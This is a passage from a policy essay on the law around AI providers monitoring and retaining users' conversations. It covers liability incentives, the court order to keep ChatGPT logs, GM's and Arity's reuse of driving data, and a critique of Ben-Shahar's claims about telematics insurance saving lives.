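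Other state laws in effect require monitoring for users' own protection. California and New York require companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. A company can hardly do this without software that examines what users write. The laws do not direct companies to call the police.

California's general privacy law also lets people ask companies to delete their data, but it makes an exception for data needed for security. That exception gives providers a clearer reason to keep evidence of misuse than the GDPR does.

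### How looking for misuse can increase liability

A provider that monitors its users may learn things that make it legally responsible. Javadi and colleagues described this problem under European law as it stood in 2020. A company that merely hosted content was not liable for illegal material until it knew about it, and then had to remove it quickly. An AI provider might therefore prefer to "play dumb" and avoid learning what its users do.

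The Digital Services Act has since weakened hosts' incentive not to look for illegal content. A host no longer loses its protection from liability just because it investigates in good faith, but it still has to act on any illegal content it finds. A company whose model wrote the illegal text may not count as a host.

In the United States, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. Courts make exceptions, such as for some therapists whose patients threaten a particular person, and for people who undertake to protect someone and do it carelessly. The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge and Jane Doe's stalker both rely on the fact that OpenAI had already flagged the accounts. The plaintiffs could not argue that OpenAI knew about the users' behavior if it had never monitored them.

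This could discourage monitoring. Suppose 20 users would each seriously injure one person. With monitoring, the provider flags 12 of them and its reports stop 6 of those, so 14 people are still injured. Six of the victims can show that the provider had flagged their attacker, and they win $10 million each. The other 8 win an average of $1 million each, so the provider pays $68 million in total. Without monitoring, all 20 people are injured, but none can prove that the provider knew. They win an average of $1 million each, and the provider pays $20 million.

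Courts could reverse the incentive not to monitor by treating a failure to monitor as negligent. If 20 victims of a provider that didn't monitor each won $5 million, the company would owe $100 million and would save money by monitoring. Legislators could instead protect companies from liability if they investigate and respond reasonably. Extending that protection to companies that ignore warnings would remove the incentive to act on them.

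### Logs kept for one purpose and demanded for another

Stored conversations can also become evidence in a dispute that has nothing to do with the user. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted.

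The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended that September, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

The users were not accused of anything, and few could have expected a newspaper's lawyers to study their chats. Removing names helps, but people often identify themselves in what they write. A promise to delete chats within 30 days holds only until a court orders otherwise. Data that a provider never stored is much safer from such an order, so zero data retention has an advantage even for users who trust the provider.

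### How driving data reached insurers

Driving data shows how companies can reuse recordings without anyone suing them. General Motors shared data from its connected cars with data brokers such as LexisNexis, which sold driving scores to insurers. In 2024, press reports revealed that many drivers had not understood this. GM stopped sharing with LexisNexis and Verisk soon afterward, according to Actuarial Review's *Bumps in the Telematics Road*.

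GM's consent process was part of the problem. One journalist's husband had opted out in the phone app, but the website had a separate setting, so GM kept collecting the couple's data. Texas sued GM in 2024, alleging that the company had buried its disclosures in 50 pages of text and had warned drivers that refusing could disable safety features.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, also took action against GM, alleging that it had recorded some drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds and sold the data without their informed consent. Under a final order from January 2026, GM cannot give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, it must generally get drivers' explicit consent before collecting such data.

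Phone apps were another source of driving data. Arity, a company owned by the insurer Allstate, supplies software that other companies build into their apps. Actuarial Review names Life360, GasBuddy and MyRadar among its partners, and reports that some people were surprised to learn they had a driving score. Texas sued Allstate and Arity in January 2025, alleging that they had secretly collected data on more than 45 million Americans. Allstate says Arity obtains consent and follows the law.

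Reuse also spreads mistakes. The Actuarial Review article reports that an insurer's app sometimes recorded the writer's husband as driving when he was on a plane during takeoff or landing. The writer could correct the app because she had installed it herself. Federal law gives people the right to see scores that data brokers sell, but people are unlikely to ask about a score they have never heard of.

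An AI provider could make the same mistake by calculating a misuse score to decide whether to review an account, then selling the score to employers who want to screen job applicants. The GDPR directly restricts such a change of purpose. In the United States, the action against GM suggests that the provider would face the greatest legal risk if the sale contradicted its promises to users.

### Do limits on tracking cost lives?

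California avoids much of this risk by prohibiting insurers from basing prices on how people drive. Insurers can use devices to verify mileage, but not to measure braking or record location. When Elon Musk asked for a change so that Tesla could use its cars' data, the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, replied that "we won't bend on protecting consumer data, privacy, and fair rates."

Ben-Shahar argued in *Privacy Protection, At What Cost* (2023) that resistance to this kind of tracking is tragic because the technology saves lives. A draft of the article, *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, claims that usage-based insurance reduces fatal accidents by roughly 30 percent, but that figure has weaker support than it appears.

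Part of the support comes from Reimers and Shiller's study of road deaths. In Ben-Shahar's account, 9 percent of drivers enrolled and fatal accidents fell by 4.61 percent, which implies a 51 percent reduction among enrolled drivers. Ben-Shahar admits that this seems almost too good to be true. The industry estimate for 2014 suggests that monitored policies made up only 4 percent of the market. If so, and if enrolled drivers had average risk, monitoring could not have produced the whole 4.61 percent decline even by preventing all their fatal accidents. Jin and Vasserman also found that Reimers and Shiller dated one insurer's program too early.

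The 30 percent figure matches Jin and Vasserman's estimate, but they measured liability claims, most of which involve no death. Monitoring might prevent many minor collisions without reducing drunk driving or extreme speeding as much.

Ben-Shahar also cites a Dutch experiment in which speeding fell by 14 percent, and compares this with a rule of thumb that a 5 percent reduction in average speed leads to 20 percent fewer deaths. But the experiment measured how much people exceeded the limit, not their average speed. A driver who speeds on 43 trips instead of 50 has cut speeding by 14 percent but may have barely changed their average speed.

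Even a smaller effect would support the case against California's rule. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If 15 percent of drivers accepted monitoring and each became 10 percent less likely to cause a death, about 600 fewer people would die each year. California's share might be about 60. That is still a serious loss, and opponents of tracking have to explain why the protection justifies it.

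Their best reply concerns reuse of the data. Ben-Shahar doubted that the transfer of driving data to police or courts was a serious worry, and asked whether it was so bad that telematics had helped convict murderers. The article came out in August 2023, seven months before the reports about GM. The state could limit reuse and still permit tracking. New York's guidelines for these programs already forbid insurers to use or sell the data for anything other than setting prices, but that restriction doesn't cover GM because it is a carmaker, not an insurer.

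Ben-Shahar makes a strong case that the car insurance pricing methods tracking could replace are unfair. Drivers with poor credit pay 122 percent more than those with the best credit, and the richest households drive about twice as far as the poorest. But California would gain less from tracking than other states because it already bans credit scores from pricing and makes mileage a main factor. Some tracking programs also charge more for driving at night, which could penalize a hospital cleaner for working a late shift.

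The dispute over consent is harder to settle. Ben-Shahar argues that drivers who install a tracker choose more clearly than people who never change their phone's default settings. Critics answer that drivers who refuse lose a discount, so poorer people are less free to protect their privacy. This objection becomes stronger as more drivers accept tracking. Matteo Carbone, a telematics advocate, told Actuarial Review that at six of the ten largest insurers, 46 to 70 percent of new customers who bought directly had usage-based policies. He expected all insurers to require tracking within five or ten years and to treat people who refuse as unusual risks. That would be the unravelling Peppet predicted, although Jin and Vasserman found little sign of it in older data.

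Ben-Shahar has since extended the argument to AI. A Social Science Research Council summary of the book *Fear of Data* compares data with pollution, which governments limit without closing every factory. For misuse monitoring, this would mean restricting who can read the logs and what else they can use them for, instead of prohibiting the logs. It would also mean comparing the harm from monitoring with the harm it prevents, which nobody can yet measure well for AI.
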